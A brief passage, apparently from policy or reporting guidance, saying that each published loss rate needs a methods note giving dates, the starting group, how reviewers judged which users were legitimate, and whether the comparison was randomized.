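Each published loss rate also needs a short note on how the provider measured it. The note should give the dates, the starting count and who was in it, how reviewers decided which users were legitimate, and whether the comparison was randomized.
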